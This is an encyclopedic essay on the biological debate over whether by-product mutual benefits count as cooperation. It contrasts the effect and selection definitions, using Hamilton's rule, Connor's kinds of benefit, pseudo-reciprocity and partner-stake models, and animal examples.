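# Whether by-product mutual benefit counts as cooperation

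## What the disagreement is about

Organisms often benefit from things that other organisms do for themselves. Elephants produce dung to get rid of waste, and dung beetles feed on it and breed in it. Biologists call the beetles' gain a by-product benefit, meaning an incidental benefit to one individual from behaviour that serves another. Such benefits are common within and between species. Biologists disagree about whether the behaviour that produces them is cooperation.

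Elephant dung benefits beetles, but producing it seems easy to rule out as cooperation. In *Social semantics*, a review of the vocabulary biologists use for social behaviour, West, Griffin and Gardner (2007) saw no use in calling dung production cooperation. West and Griffin (2024) later gave the reason in *Microbial Primer*: the beetles' liking for dung explains nothing about how dung production evolved in elephants.

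Two gazelles on open ground may move to stand side by side. A predator can seize only one of them in a strike. If a pair draws no more attacks than a lone animal, each gazelle roughly halves its own risk and its neighbour's by standing there. Both animals benefit, and an observer could easily describe them as cooperating. Yet each gazelle's own safety is enough to explain why it stands there, just as the elephant's need to empty its gut is enough to explain the dung.

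The disagreement is about which of two definitions of cooperation to use in such cases. Behaviour is cooperation under the effect definition if it benefits another individual. The selection definition adds the condition that natural selection favours the behaviour at least partly because of that benefit. Sachs and colleagues built a framework on the effect definition in 2004, and West and colleagues argued for the selection definition in 2007. The gazelles cooperate under the effect definition, but under the selection definition they cooperate only if natural selection favours standing together at least partly because it makes the neighbour safer.

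Taken literally, the effect definition also counts the elephant as a cooperator. Some biologists who define cooperation by its effects avoid this by requiring that both sides gain. Bshary and Bronstein (2004), in *Game Structures in Mutualistic Interactions*, use the verb "to cooperate" for behaviour that raises a partner's fitness, but keep the noun "cooperation" for interactions from which both partners gain. The elephant gets nothing from the beetles, so the noun does not apply, though the verb arguably does. Usage was still unsettled twenty years later, when Bronstein and Sridhar (2024), in *Connecting and integrating cooperation within and between species*, remarked that biologists define the word in many ways and quoted the selection definition as one of them.

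### Fitness, actors and recipients

In natural selection, inherited traits become more common when their bearers leave more surviving offspring than others do. An individual's fitness is its lifetime reproductive success. The actor is the individual that performs a behaviour, and a recipient is another individual that the behaviour affects.

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton sorted social behaviours by whether they raise or lower the fitness of each party, and biologists still write his categories as pairs of signs, with the actor's first. A behaviour that raises the fitness of both is +/+, or mutual benefit. One that lowers the actor's fitness and raises the recipient's is −/+, or altruism. Alarm calls are a standard example of altruism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* describes a group of vervet monkeys in which some call when they see a predator and others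 keep quiet. A quiet monkey is less likely to be attacked and still benefits from its neighbours' calls, so the puzzle is why selection has not removed the callers.

The signs describe absolute effects over a whole lifetime. A behaviour counts as + for the actor if the actor ends up with more offspring than it would otherwise have had, even if a companion gains more. West and colleagues illustrate this with a group of two, in which either animal can give up an amount *x* of its own fitness to produce a benefit of 3*x* that the two share equally. An animal that does so alone gets back 1.5*x*, a net gain of 0.5*x*, while its idle companion gains 1.5*x*. Some biologists have called such behaviour "weakly altruistic" because the actor gains less than its companion. But the actor still does better than if it had stayed idle, so the behaviour is +/+, and selection can favour it for its benefit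 to the actor alone.

Altruism needs a different explanation, which is indirect fitness. An individual passes on its genes through its own offspring, which biologists call direct fitness. It also passes them on indirectly by helping relatives reproduce, because relatives carry many of the same genes. The value of this help to the actor depends on relatedness, written *r*, which measures the genetic similarity between actor and recipient. It is 1 between members of a clone, one half between full siblings in most animals, and zero between individuals no more similar than two picked at random from the population. Hamilton defined *r* by shared ancestry. Biologists now include any relevant genetic similarity, however it arose, though kinship is still the usual source (Birch and Okasha 2015).

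Hamilton's rule puts these quantities together. Selection favours a behaviour when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *b* is the gain in fitness to the recipient and *c* the cost in fitness to the actor. Suppose a behaviour costs the actor one offspring and gives its full sister three more. Then *r* × *b* is 1.5, which exceeds 1, and the behaviour spreads although the actor itself loses by it. Biologists call this process kin selection.

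The rule also shows that the two definitions can differ only over +/+ behaviours. In altruism *c* is positive, so the inequality can hold only because of the term containing *b*, the benefit to the recipient. When selection favours an altruistic act, it does so because of that benefit, and both definitions count the act as cooperation. In a +/+ behaviour the actor gains, so *c* is negative and the inequality holds even if *b* is zero. The recipient's benefit may have helped the behaviour to spread, or it may have made no difference. These two cases cannot be told apart by their signs, because elephant dung is +/+ and so is a favour that one animal does another to get something in return.

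### Three meanings of "why"

Someone who asks why one animal helps another may want to know what the behaviour does for the other animal, what selection favoured it for, or what the helper wants. In everyday talk about people, the answers tend to coincide. For example, we call two neighbours cooperative when each means to help the other and does so. In biology the answers often differ, and much of the confusion over cooperation comes from answering one of these questions when someone has asked another.

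Biologists' standard distinction between proximate and ultimate explanations covers part of this. A proximate explanation describes the mechanism that produces a behaviour in the individual, including any perceptions and desires. An ultimate explanation describes the fitness consequences that led selection to favour the behaviour. Ernst Mayr drew the contrast in 1961, and the animal behaviour researcher Niko Tinbergen supplied a well-known example. Black-headed gulls carry broken eggshells out of their nests. The proximate explanation is that a gull tends to remove objects that are white or egg-coloured, frilly at the edge and very light. The ultimate explanation is that removing the shells makes herring gulls and other aerial predators less likely to find the brood. Each explanation can fully answer its own question without answering the other, and nothing suggests that the gull is thinking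 of predators when it picks up a shell.

The same holds when the actor does have wants. Brain-imaging experiments that West and colleagues discuss found that punishing people who fail to cooperate activates the dorsal striatum, a region involved in reward. So people punish partly because they find it satisfying. Why they evolved to find it satisfying is a separate question, and answering it requires identifying some gain in fitness, direct or indirect.

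The selection definition is about ultimate explanation, so whether an actor satisfies it doesn't depend on whether the actor wishes to help. Users of the effect definition also set motives aside, and Bshary and Bronstein state that their use of "cooperate" implies no intention. Bronstein and Sridhar quote a less clear definition, on which cooperation is two or more individuals acting to achieve a shared goal. If "goal" means something the individuals have in mind, that definition excludes much of what biologists study as cooperation.

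A definition based on what the actor wants would exclude bacteria, which are among the best-studied cooperators under the selection definition. Many bacteria release siderophores, molecules that scavenge iron from the surroundings. Making them uses a cell's resources, and its neighbours can take up the iron too. West and Griffin describe several experiments on shared products of this kind, in which researchers mixed producing and non-producing cells and controlled relatedness, for example by varying how many cells founded each new population. The producers won when relatedness was high, but the non-producers eliminated them when it was low. Because changing relatedness changed who received the benefit, these results are good evidence that the benefit to neighbours helps maintain the trait, which the selection definition requires regardless of what a bacterium might want.

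Infections show a similar pattern, though the evidence is less direct. In the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* gradually lose the ability to make siderophores. West and Griffin attribute this to low relatedness, which lets non-producers use the siderophores that others make. Once the cells stop producing siderophores, they step up another way of getting iron, which seems less efficient but which no neighbour can exploit. They evidently still need to scavenge iron, so a lack of need doesn't seem to explain the loss.

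### Where the term came from

The idea of by-product mutualism, an interaction in which each party receives by-product benefits from the other, came from work on interactions between animals of the same species. Biologists usually trace it to a 1975 review of kin selection by Mary Jane West-Eberhard. According to *Revisiting West-Eberhard 1975*, an introduction to an interview with her on Reflections on Papers Past, she wrote the review because she thought her colleagues were overstating the importance of close relatedness. Some of the social behaviour she described needed no relatedness and was "maintained by ordinary selfish behaviour incidentally benefiting neighbours" (quoted in Connor 1995, *The Benefits of Mutualism*). Bshary and Bronstein credit the name to a 1983 paper by Jerram Brown.

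Ecologists generally use "mutualism" only for beneficial relations between different species, such as plants and their pollinators, while many students of animal behaviour have used it for any behaviour that benefits both parties. Bshary and Bronstein therefore call the term "by-product mutualism" confusing, since its inventor meant it for interactions within a species, although the idea applies equally well between species. Authors also differ on whether each party must benefit from the other's behaviour. Connor's definition of by-product mutualism requires this, but *Chapter 13 Web Topics*, Oxford University Press' supplement to a textbook on animal communication, allows a one-sided form in which one animal places itself where it can profit from another's efforts.

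Early writers mostly assumed that by-product mutualism was a kind of cooperation. West and colleagues note that Brown himself used "cooperation" and "mutualism" interchangeably. According to Connor's summary, Rothstein and Pierotti's 1988 classification listed one-way benefits as "by-product benefits" but called cases in which both parties gain "simultaneous cooperation". This is nearly the same distinction we intuitively draw between the elephant and the gazelles. In 1992 Mesterton-Gibbons and Dugatkin named by-product mutualism as one of three categories of cooperation among unrelated individuals, alongside reciprocity and behaviour that evolves through selection between groups. The requirement that selection must have favoured the behaviour for its benefit to the recipient therefore conflicted with established usage.

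Both sides accept that by-product benefits exist and are not hard to explain. The difficulty with cooperation is usually modelled as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated than if both refused. By-product mutualism offers no such temptation to refuse. A gazelle that moved away from its neighbour to deny it protection would also give up its own safety. Bshary and Bronstein infer that such interactions should be common in nature, and suspect that theorists have neglected them because there is little to explain when neither party makes a sacrifice. Six and Biedermann (2023), in *Fidelity or love the one you're with*, likewise describe by-product mutualisms as ubiquitous but seldom included in models of mutualism. They write that the benefits arise from normal life processes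 and require nothing extra from the organism that provides them.

The choice of definition therefore affects what biologists are counting when they say that cooperation is common, and what they have explained when they say how it evolved. If the gazelles are cooperating, then much cooperation was never a puzzle for Darwin's theory. If they are not, a biologist who sees two animals benefit from each other's company must still find out whether the benefit to the other animal played any part in the behaviour's evolution. West and colleagues concede that this may be hard to determine for many +/+ behaviours.

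## How a benefit passes from one individual to another

Whether a recipient's gain helped a behaviour to evolve depends partly on how the gain reached the recipient. In 1995 Connor proposed sorting mutually beneficial interactions by how the benefit passes between individuals. Earlier schemes had mostly sorted them by what the parties get from each other, such as pollination or protection, or by how long they stay together. Connor thought this inadequate because the same behaviour can have different causes in different species. Grooming, for example, may spread through kin selection in one species and through reciprocity in another.

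### Three kinds of benefit

In Connor's scheme, an organism can obtain a benefit from another in three ways. One is to use a by-product of something the other does for itself. Hornbills, for example, accompany dwarf mongooses and catch the prey that the mongooses disturb. The mongooses are looking for their own food and do nothing extra to feed the hornbills.

The other organism may instead invest in the benefit, giving something up to help because helping brings a return. Some acacias grow swollen thorns that ants live in and small food bodies that the ants eat. Connor sees no use for either to a tree without ants. In return, the ants drive off animals that would eat the tree. Connor also counts help to relatives as investment, because kin selection provides a return.

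Finally, an organism may take a benefit at another's expense, as a tapeworm takes food from its host. Connor called such benefits "purloined", but *Invested, extracted and byproduct benefits* (Connor 2007) calls them "extracted". They belong in a theory of mutual benefit because the victim sometimes gains more than it loses. Cowbirds lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, including oropendolas, and the cowbird chicks eat botfly larvae that infest their nestmates. Where botflies are a serious threat, the hosts do better with a cowbird in the nest and don't discriminate against its eggs. Oropendolas that nest beside certain wasps or bees suffer few botflies, so the cowbird is only a parasite there and the hosts discriminate against its eggs.

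### Six possible origins of mutualism

Each party to a mutualism receives at least one of these kinds of benefit, which gives six possible pairs. Connor treats these as six ways a mutualism could begin.

| What the two parties receive | Example |
|---|---|
| By-product and by-product | Cormorants drive fish together |
| By-product and purloined | Cowbird chicks eat botfly larvae in their hosts' nests |
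| By-product and invested | Black cherry trees make nectar for ants that kill caterpillars |
| Purloined and invested | Damselfish guard and weed the algae they eat |
| Invested and invested | Suspected cases only |
| Purloined and purloined | None known |

Connor suggested that most or all mutualisms between species began with one of the three pairs that include a by-product. A by-product exists before either party evolves a trait for providing it, so selection can build on it. Yucca moths seem to be an example. A female lays her eggs in a yucca flower and then actively pollinates it, using specialised structures to gather and transfer the pollen, so that her larvae will have seeds to eat. *Greya politella*, a moth from a closely related group, also pollinates the plant whose seeds its larvae eat, but only passively, which suggests that the yucca moth's investment grew out of a by-product.

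Later evolution can hide the fact that a relationship began with a by-product benefit. The ants on acacias may have first protected the trees by eating plant-eating insects. Today they only throw the insects off, so if the relationship did begin with hunting, the ants' behavior no longer shows it.

### Investing in another's self-interest

By-product benefits can flow one way or both ways. Dung beetles gain from elephants and give nothing back. Hornbills and mongooses both gain, because hornbills catch prey that the mongooses disturb, and mongooses benefit when hornbills react to a predator that threatens both species. Neither species has to do anything here that it would not do for itself, so this much of the interaction is a by-product mutualism.

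But the hornbills also warn of birds of prey that hunt mongooses and are no danger to hornbills. They don't react to birds of prey that hunt neither. Self-protection can't explain the extra warnings, and Connor interprets them as an investment, because a mongoose that escapes will go on disturbing prey for the hornbills to catch. In 1986 he had named this pattern pseudo-reciprocity. One individual gives something up to help another, whose self-serving behaviour then brings the helper more by-product benefits.

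The black cherry shows how this kind of investment could evolve step by step. Ants eat tent caterpillars, so a tree with ants on it suffers less damage. A tree that secretes a little nectar attracts more ants, which eat more caterpillars. If the tree gains more from the reduced damage than it loses in sugar, selection favours making nectar. The ants' hunting need not change. The investment does not have to be food. In *Why mutual helping in most natural systems is neither conflict-free nor based on maximal conflict*, Bshary, Zuberbühler and van Schaik give the example of plants that release airborne chemicals when insects feed on them. Parasitic wasps use the chemicals to find the insects and lay eggs in them, which kills the insects.

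In ordinary reciprocity, both sides give something up to help, and each depends on the other to return the favour. In pseudo-reciprocity, only one side needs to give something up, so a single interaction can contain two kinds of behaviour. For example, a tree makes nectar because feeding ants brings it protection, while the ants would hunt caterpillars even if the tree gained nothing. Both behaviours count as cooperation if benefiting another is enough, but only making nectar counts if selection must have favoured the behaviour partly because of that benefit.

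Biologists can miss how a benefit passes between individuals when they give the whole interaction one label. Some animals call others to food and are then safer from predators because they feed in company. Mesterton-Gibbons and Dugatkin classed this as by-product mutualism. Connor objected that only the feeding is ordinary selfish behaviour. In his view, the call is an investment, and the caller benefits from it because the animals that answer come to eat for their own sake.

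### Whether either side can cheat

Connor claimed that neither party to pseudo-reciprocity can cheat. A cherry tree that withheld its sugar would lose ants, and an ant that left the caterpillars alone would lose a meal. Leimar and McNamara (2023) accept the main point in *Game theory in biology*, writing that controlling cheats is not a primary consideration in pseudo-reciprocity because the partner has an immediate interest in doing what helps the investor.

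Connor allowed an exception, since a recipient may give false information about how much help it needs. A young bird fed by an unrelated helper might beg as if it were hungrier than it is. It could still provide every by-product the helper expected, but the helper would have given it more food than necessary. Investments can also go to waste when another species takes them or the right partner is absent. Connor cites a plant that limits this waste by making food bodies for ants only when the ants are present.

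Cleaner fish pose a more serious problem for the claim that neither side can cheat. They eat parasites off the skin of larger "client" fish, which benefits the clients. But Leimar and McNamara note that cleaners prefer to bite off the client's mucus, and clients respond by leaving or chasing them. A cleaner that bites still serves itself but harms the client. The claim therefore holds only while the partner's most rewarding option also helps the investor.

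Bshary and colleagues argue that even pure by-product relationships tend to develop conflicts of interest. Their main example is joint hunting by groupers and moray eels on reefs. Each fish positions itself to catch prey and swallows whatever it catches, so all the benefits to the partner are by-products. But some partners are more useful than others, and in laboratory experiments groupers chose the better collaborators. When animals choose their partners, an animal can benefit from investing in being chosen. It can then also benefit from investing as little as possible, and only the risk of losing the partner prevents this.

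Field observations support part of this argument. Where partners are plentiful, groupers seldom start a joint hunt and instead join morays already on the move. Which species makes the effort to start a hunt therefore seems to depend on how many partners are available. But in every successful hunt the researchers observed, the fish that caught the prey immediately stopped collaborating. So far, it is only a prediction that a fish would invest in collaboration by continuing to hunt to make itself a more attractive partner.

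### When acting pays whatever the partner does

The difference between by-product benefits and costly help is easy to see in numbers. Suppose each of two animals can perform an act that costs it 1 and gives its partner 2. If the act also gives the actor 3, for example by making it safer, its payoffs are:

| | Partner acts | Partner does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor acts** | 4 | 2 |
| **Actor does not act** | 2 | 0 |

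An animal that acts alone gets 3 − 1 = 2, and it gets 2 more if its partner acts as well. Acting always leaves it better off by 2, whatever the partner does. Now suppose the act gives the actor nothing, while the cost and the partner's benefit stay the same:

| | Partner acts | Partner does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor acts** | 1 | −1 |
| **Actor does not act** | 2 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Acting leaves an animal worse off by 1 whatever its partner does, although both animals get 1 if both act and nothing if neither does. The partner gains 2 from the act in both tables, so that gain can't explain why acting benefits the actor in only one of them. In a single encounter between unrelated animals, acting benefits the actor only when it gains more from the act than it loses.

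Animals in the second situation may still help each other if they meet repeatedly. In tit-for-tat, an animal helps at the first meeting and then copies its partner's last move, so a partner that refuses to help soon loses help itself. Leimar and McNamara describe an experiment that rewarded pairs of blue jays according to each kind of payoff. The birds did not learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but they did when cooperating brought a larger reward whatever the partner did. The experiment tested learning within a lifetime rather than evolution, but it suggests that repeated meetings alone are often not enough to produce reciprocity.

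Evolution can also change the payoffs. Hamlets are fish that produce both eggs and sperm, and eggs take more resources to make. A hamlet that released all its eggs at once would risk its partner fertilising them and leaving to find another fish with eggs. Hamlets instead pair up late in the afternoon and take turns releasing small batches. Bshary and colleagues report an analysis by Friedman and Hammerstein, who found that a fish gains less by leaving after one batch than by staying, because it would have to find a new partner before sunset. Releasing its own eggs in turn is then in the fish's immediate interest. Friedman and Hammerstein concluded that the small batches had turned a prisoner's dilemma into pseudo-reciprocity.

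### Common enemies

A change in the environment can have a similar effect. According to the common-enemy hypothesis, which goes back to the naturalist Peter Kropotkin, organisms are more likely to cooperate when conditions are harsh. Suppose that driving off predators lowers an animal's payoff by 1 and raises its neighbour's by 2. If the animal itself is in little danger, it gains almost nothing from the effort, and its payoffs are close to those in the second table. If predators become a serious threat to it, its own safety may be worth 3, and the payoffs become those in the first. Neither animal is then tempted to leave the work to the other, because each needs to do it for its own safety.

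Seals' behaviour roughly fits the hypothesis. Bshary and colleagues report that seals swim closer together when crossing waters with great white sharks, which lowers the risk to each seal and its neighbours.

Harsher conditions don't always have this effect. Suppose one animal can drive off a weak predator, but it takes two to drive off a strong one. When the strong predator arrives, an animal that defends alone wastes its effort, so it should defend only if it expects its neighbour to do the same. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016), in *By-product mutualism and the ambiguous effects of harsher environments*, modelled pairs of players who produce or defend something valuable, and found that harsher conditions can make them either more or less likely to do so.

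De Jaegher (2017), in *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies*, found that the effect of adversity on cooperation depends on complementarity, the degree to which the value of one defender's effort depends on the other's. When complementarity is low, adversity encourages cooperation. When it is high, adversity encourages cooperation only if cooperating requires a large sacrifice, and discourages it if the sacrifice is small. If the level of adversity can change in response to the defenders, only the lowest degrees of complementarity still favour the common-enemy hypothesis, which holds that adversity encourages cooperation. According to De Jaegher (2019), in *Harsh environments*, the effect is also ambiguous for a pure public good, one that everyone can use without leaving less for others.

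### Helping to enlarge the group

Sometimes the by-product that benefits an animal is the presence of others. In many bird species, some adults help to raise chicks that are not their own. Connor suggested in 1986 that a helper might gain even from an unrelated chick, because the chick would later defend the territory for its own sake and the helper would share the protection. Biologists call the general idea group augmentation, in which helping makes the group larger and each member does better as a result. It is a form of pseudo-reciprocity, in which the helper puts effort into feeding the chick and later benefits from the chick's self-serving behaviour.

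Superb starlings in Kenya seem to fit this explanation well. Their groups have 7 to 60 members, and birds in larger groups survive better and raise more young. *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (Earl, Carter and colleagues, 2025) reports a 20-year study in which helpers preferred relatives but often helped unrelated birds, even when relatives had nests that needed help on the same day.

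If enlarging the group were the only reason for helping non-relatives, it shouldn't matter which nest in the group a bird helped. To test this, Earl and colleagues randomly reassigned the helping among the available unrelated birds 5,000 times. The actual help was much more concentrated on particular partners than in these random assignments. Many birds also swapped roles over the years, later helping a bird that had helped at their own nest. This happened in 142 of the 528 pairs in which the researchers could have observed it. Allowing for kinship, the rate of helping was 169% higher in reciprocating pairs than in others. Group augmentation may still explain why the starlings help at all, but it doesn't account for their choice of partners.

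The swapping also doesn't show that by-product benefits are unimportant. *New paper* (2023), a biologist's blog post about a review of the subject, calls the choice between reciprocity and pseudo-reciprocity a false dichotomy. Helping a friend survive can make it more willing to help in return, and also keeps it alive to return the help and to notice predators. These effects are hard to separate in long relationships, and the starlings' partnerships may well combine them.

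### A stake in a partner's survival

An animal has a stake in another when it benefits from the other's continued presence and wellbeing. In *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, Barclay (2025) treats pseudo-reciprocity and group augmentation as names for this principle. His simplest example is a tree that grows leaves for photosynthesis and incidentally shades the animals beneath it. Those animals would gain by keeping the tree alive, even though it could never detect their help.

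Bshary and colleagues describe a proposal by Roberts to replace relatedness in Hamilton's rule with a coefficient *s*, for stake, so that selection favours helping when *s* × *b* > *c*. Unlike relatedness, a stake can change quickly. In one species of slave-making ant, several unrelated queens start a nest together and rapidly produce workers to defend it. A queen that did less than her share would put the whole nest at risk, including herself. Once there are enough workers, the queens fight to the death until one remains.

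The comparison with relatedness is also limited, because a gene can gain from any extra offspring a relative has, whereas a helper with a stake in its partner needs that partner to remain available and able to cooperate. Barclay points out that the helper therefore has no interest in the partner's reproduction as such.

A stake should also shrink when a partner is easy to replace. Connor had suggested that animals would invest in companions who provide large by-product benefits and are hard to replace, if a small investment could help those companions greatly. Barclay's model formalizes the point about replacement. Two individuals repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma in which helping lowers the helper's payoff by *c* and raises the partner's by *b*, and both cooperate as long as the other does. The pair continues after each round with probability *w*, so they can expect 1/(1 − *w*) rounds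 together. The relationship is therefore worth (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) to each.

Now one of them can pay a single cost *a* to raise the chance that its partner remains available by Δ*w*. If the partner is lost anyway, the survivor can replace it with an equally good one with probability *f*. Help that nobody observes pays when

(1 − *f*) × Δ*w* × (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *a*

The helper gains only if its help keeps a partner it would otherwise have lost and could not have replaced. With the benefit of 2 and cost of 1 from the prisoner's dilemma above, and *w* = 0.75, the relationship is worth 4. Help that raises the partner's chance of remaining from 75% to 87.5% is then worth 0.5 if no replacement exists, but only 0.1 if there is an 80% chance of finding one. If that help costs the helper 0.3, it is worth giving only in the first case.

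When others can see whether an individual helps, failing to help may damage its reputation. Suppose both the partner and the possible replacement would refuse to cooperate with anyone they saw withhold help. With the same numbers, visible help is worth 3.5 when replacement is impossible and 4 when it is certain. Being able to change partners now makes helping more worthwhile, since the next partner may be watching. Barclay finds that this reversal requires observers to punish a failure to help with a probability greater than Δ*w*/(1 − *w*), the share of the risk to the partner that the help removes. Here that share is one half.

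The result also qualifies Bshary and colleagues' argument that partner choice turns by-products into investments. Partner choice should encourage investments that potential partners can see, but weaken any reason to keep a current partner alive when no one is watching. Barclay's main model has only one possible replacement, who is as good as the original partner. Someone with an unusually valuable partner would have more reason to help in secret.

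Experiments with people support the theory's account of stakes. Pleasant and Barclay had participants play a prisoner's dilemma and let them help their partners anonymously. Participants paid to keep a cooperative partner in the game, but were not particularly willing to pay just to increase that partner's earnings. They were also less willing to save a partner when a good replacement was available than when there was none or only a bad one.

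## Cooperation defined by its effect on others

Sachs, Mueller, Wilcox and Bull base their 2004 review, *The Evolution of Cooperation*, on the effect definition, calling an act cooperative if one individual performs it and another benefits. The actor may gain or lose by it, and the recipient need not give anything back. Mongooses flush out prey for hornbills, cherry trees make nectar for ants, and starlings feed other birds' chicks. They do so for different reasons, but under this definition the reasons don't affect whether the behaviour is cooperation.

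Sachs and colleagues then give three general models of how selection could maintain such acts. In directed reciprocation, an individual helps partners who help it in return. In the shared-genes model, it helps relatives. In the by-product model, it acts in its own interest and another individual benefits incidentally. By-products are therefore one of the main explanations of cooperation in this framework.

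### Why start from effects

Sachs and colleagues wanted to analyse one partner at a time because different explanations often apply to the two sides of an interaction, as with the cherry tree and its ants. If "cooperation" refers to what one individual does for another, a biologist can ask separately what maintains the tree's nectar and what maintains the ants' hunting.

They also wanted to place acts on a scale from helpful to harmful. An act may raise another individual's fitness, lower it or make no difference, and its effect can change with conditions. For example, Bshary and Bergmüller (2008), in *Distinguishing four fundamental approaches to the evolution of helping*, suggest that cleaner fish may eat more of their clients' mucus when the clients carry few parasites, and so become increasingly parasitic. Such cleaners would move along the scale from helping towards harming, and a biologist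 could describe the change without knowing what their feeding behaviour evolved for.

### Helping, cooperation and altruism

Lehmann and Keller (2006), in *The evolution of cooperation and altruism*, accept the broad category but call it "helping". They define helping as cooperation if it raises the helper's direct fitness and as altruism if it lowers that fitness. They criticise Sachs and colleagues' 2004 review for not separating the two clearly. For instance, they find it unclear from the review whether an individual that helps in return for help ends up with higher or lower fitness.

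By-products count as cooperation on this scheme. In Lehmann and Keller's model, an individual pays a cost *C* to produce a total benefit *B*. A fraction *f* of the benefit comes straight back to it, and the rest goes to others. If the individuals are unrelated and never meet again, helping spreads when

*f* × *B* > *C*

Suppose an animal gives up 1 unit of benefit to guard a nest, and its guarding produces 6 units that the whole group shares equally. In a group of four, the guard gets back 1.5, a net gain of 0.5. In a group of eight, it gets back only 0.75 and would do better not to guard. Lehmann and Keller note that earlier authors had used "by-product mutualism" or "weak altruism" for helping that leaves the helper better off, as in the group of four.

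The companions' share of the benefit, (1 − *f*) × *B*, doesn't appear in the condition. So Lehmann and Keller's "cooperation" includes behaviour that would have evolved even if it didn't benefit the recipient, which the selection definition excludes.

It also includes reciprocity, which benefits the actor only if partners are likely enough to meet again and to remember what the other did. Suppose two animals have a 90% chance of meeting again and an 80% chance of remembering correctly, and each matches the help it remembers receiving. A benefit of 2 then counts for 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 in the model, which exceeds a loss of 1 from helping. Guarding a nest and returning favours are both cooperation here because both raise the actor's direct fitness, though in different ways.

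Bshary and Bergmüller also use "helping" for any behaviour that raises another individual's direct fitness, which includes by-products. They reserve "cooperation" for interactions in which two members of the same species raise each other's lifetime fitness, and call the equivalent between species "mutualism". By-product benefits can count as either if each individual benefits the other. They describe by-product benefits as the simplest form of cooperation.

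They also distinguish immediate effects from lifetime ones. Someone who pays an unrelated companion's restaurant bill is worse off that evening, so the payment is at first an investment. If such payments tend to bring favours in return, they benefit both people over a lifetime. A payer who never gets anything back has behaved cooperatively, but the interaction was not cooperation.

Lee Dugatkin's 1997 textbook on animal cooperation divides it into by-product mutualism, reciprocity, kin selection and group selection. Bshary and Bergmüller object that these are different kinds of thing: kin selection is a way for a behaviour to raise fitness, by-product mutualism and reciprocity are strategies, and competition between groups is an ecological condition. The same objection seems to apply to the three models of Sachs and colleagues, which put shared genes alongside reciprocation and by-products.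 But the objection is to how Sachs and colleagues explain cooperation, and someone could accept their definition without accepting the three models.

### The case for counting by-products

The best argument for the effect definition is that biologists can often measure a behaviour's effects without knowing how it evolved. For example, some animals help to raise others' young. Researchers test whether this benefits the breeders by comparing how many offspring the breeders raise with and without helpers, as Bergmüller, Johnstone and colleagues (2007) describe in *Integrating cooperative breeding into theoretical concepts of cooperation*.

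Organisms can help each other without having evolved to do so. *Pleiotropic mutations can rapidly evolve to directly benefit self and cooperative partner* describes a community of two yeast strains that researchers engineered to feed each other. One strain needs lysine and releases hypoxanthine, and the other needs hypoxanthine and releases lysine. The researchers named the system "Cooperation that is Synthetic and Mutually Obligatory". The name is natural if cooperation depends only on effects, even though selection had not favoured either strain for feeding the other when the researchers put them together.

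It can also be very hard to show that a benefit is purely a by-product. *Cooperation built the Tower of Babel* (Taborsky 2007) points out that lions chasing the same prey always influence each other's movements. To show that a lion is doing nothing extra for its partner, a researcher would have to show that the partner's presence changes neither the lion's behaviour nor its costs. Taborsky thinks this is hardly possible in natural conditions, and considers the term "by-product mutualism" useless partly for that reason. Under the effect definition, a biologist can call the hunt cooperation without settling whether the benefit is purely a by-product.

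This advantage is limited because lifetime fitness is hard to measure, and a good meal today is only indirect evidence of it. Once Sachs and colleagues have called an act cooperation, they also still have to ask why it evolved to decide which of their three models explains it.

Another argument is that many mutualisms begin with by-products. If Connor is right, a definition of cooperation that excludes by-products leaves out its early stages. Under the effect definition, the yucca moths' active pollination and the passive pollination that may have preceded it are both cooperation, so a biologist can study them as one subject.

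Biologists can study by-products as a source of cooperation without calling them cooperation, just as palaeontologists study feathers on dinosaurs that could not fly without calling those dinosaurs flying animals.

### Lions and vultures

Sachs and colleagues themselves raise the case of vultures that feed on the remains of lions' kills. By their definition, the lions cooperate with the vultures. This sounds as odd as saying that elephants cooperate with dung beetles.

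Sachs and colleagues could reply that they are using "cooperation" as a technical term. The kill benefits the vultures, and the by-product model correctly explains why. Someone can use the word this way without believing that lions hunt for the vultures' sake or expecting lions to leave more meat when vultures are hungry.

A more serious problem is that incidental benefits are very common. A mouse that strays into the open may feed an owl. The mouse loses and the owl gains, so the effects are −/+, as they are for an altruistic alarm call. Bshary and Bergmüller call a −/+ outcome altruism only if it is due to "mutual agreement", and otherwise parasitism or predation. Connor leaves mistakes and deceit out of his list of ways benefits pass between individuals. But agreement and mistakes are not fitness effects. Even biologists who classify interactions by their outcomes seem to need another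 criterion to avoid counting victims as helpers.

### Narrower definitions

Biologists have several ways to exclude such cases without asking whether selection favoured an act for its benefit to the recipient. They can require that both parties gain, that the parties act together, or that both gain and at least one has a trait for obtaining the benefit. These requirements give different results:

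| Case | Another benefits | Both gain | They act together | Both gain and one has a trait for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vultures eat from a lion's kill | Yes | No | No | No |
| Two plants happen to grow side by side and benefit each other | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gazelles stand together for safety | Yes | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Jackals catch more by hunting together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
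| A monkey's alarm call saves a neighbour at a cost to the caller | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jackals hunt together and catch nothing | No | No | Yes | No |

### Requiring both parties to gain

Like Bshary and Bronstein, Bergmüller and colleagues reserve the noun "cooperation" for interactions from which everyone involved gains. This definition includes the gazelles but excludes the lions and vultures. It also excludes one-sided altruism, which many biologists consider the most important kind of cooperation to explain. Bergmüller and colleagues can still describe the alarm call as "cooperative behaviour", since they use that term for any act that raises another's fitness. Taborsky complains that, under these definitions, a cooperative action need not be part of a cooperative interaction.

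A definition of cooperation that requires a two-way benefit explains little about why either party behaves as it does. Suppose lions began to find carcasses by watching where vultures gather. Lions and vultures would then benefit each other, so their relationship would count as cooperation, even if the vultures' behaviour hadn't changed.

*The Limits of Our Explanation*, a paper on cooperation in the bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, argues for focusing on interactions because an act that straightforwardly benefits the actor needs no special explanation. It therefore reserves "mutual benefit" for outcomes in which both agents gain. But the gazelles' shared safety also benefits both of them, and it needs no special explanation either.

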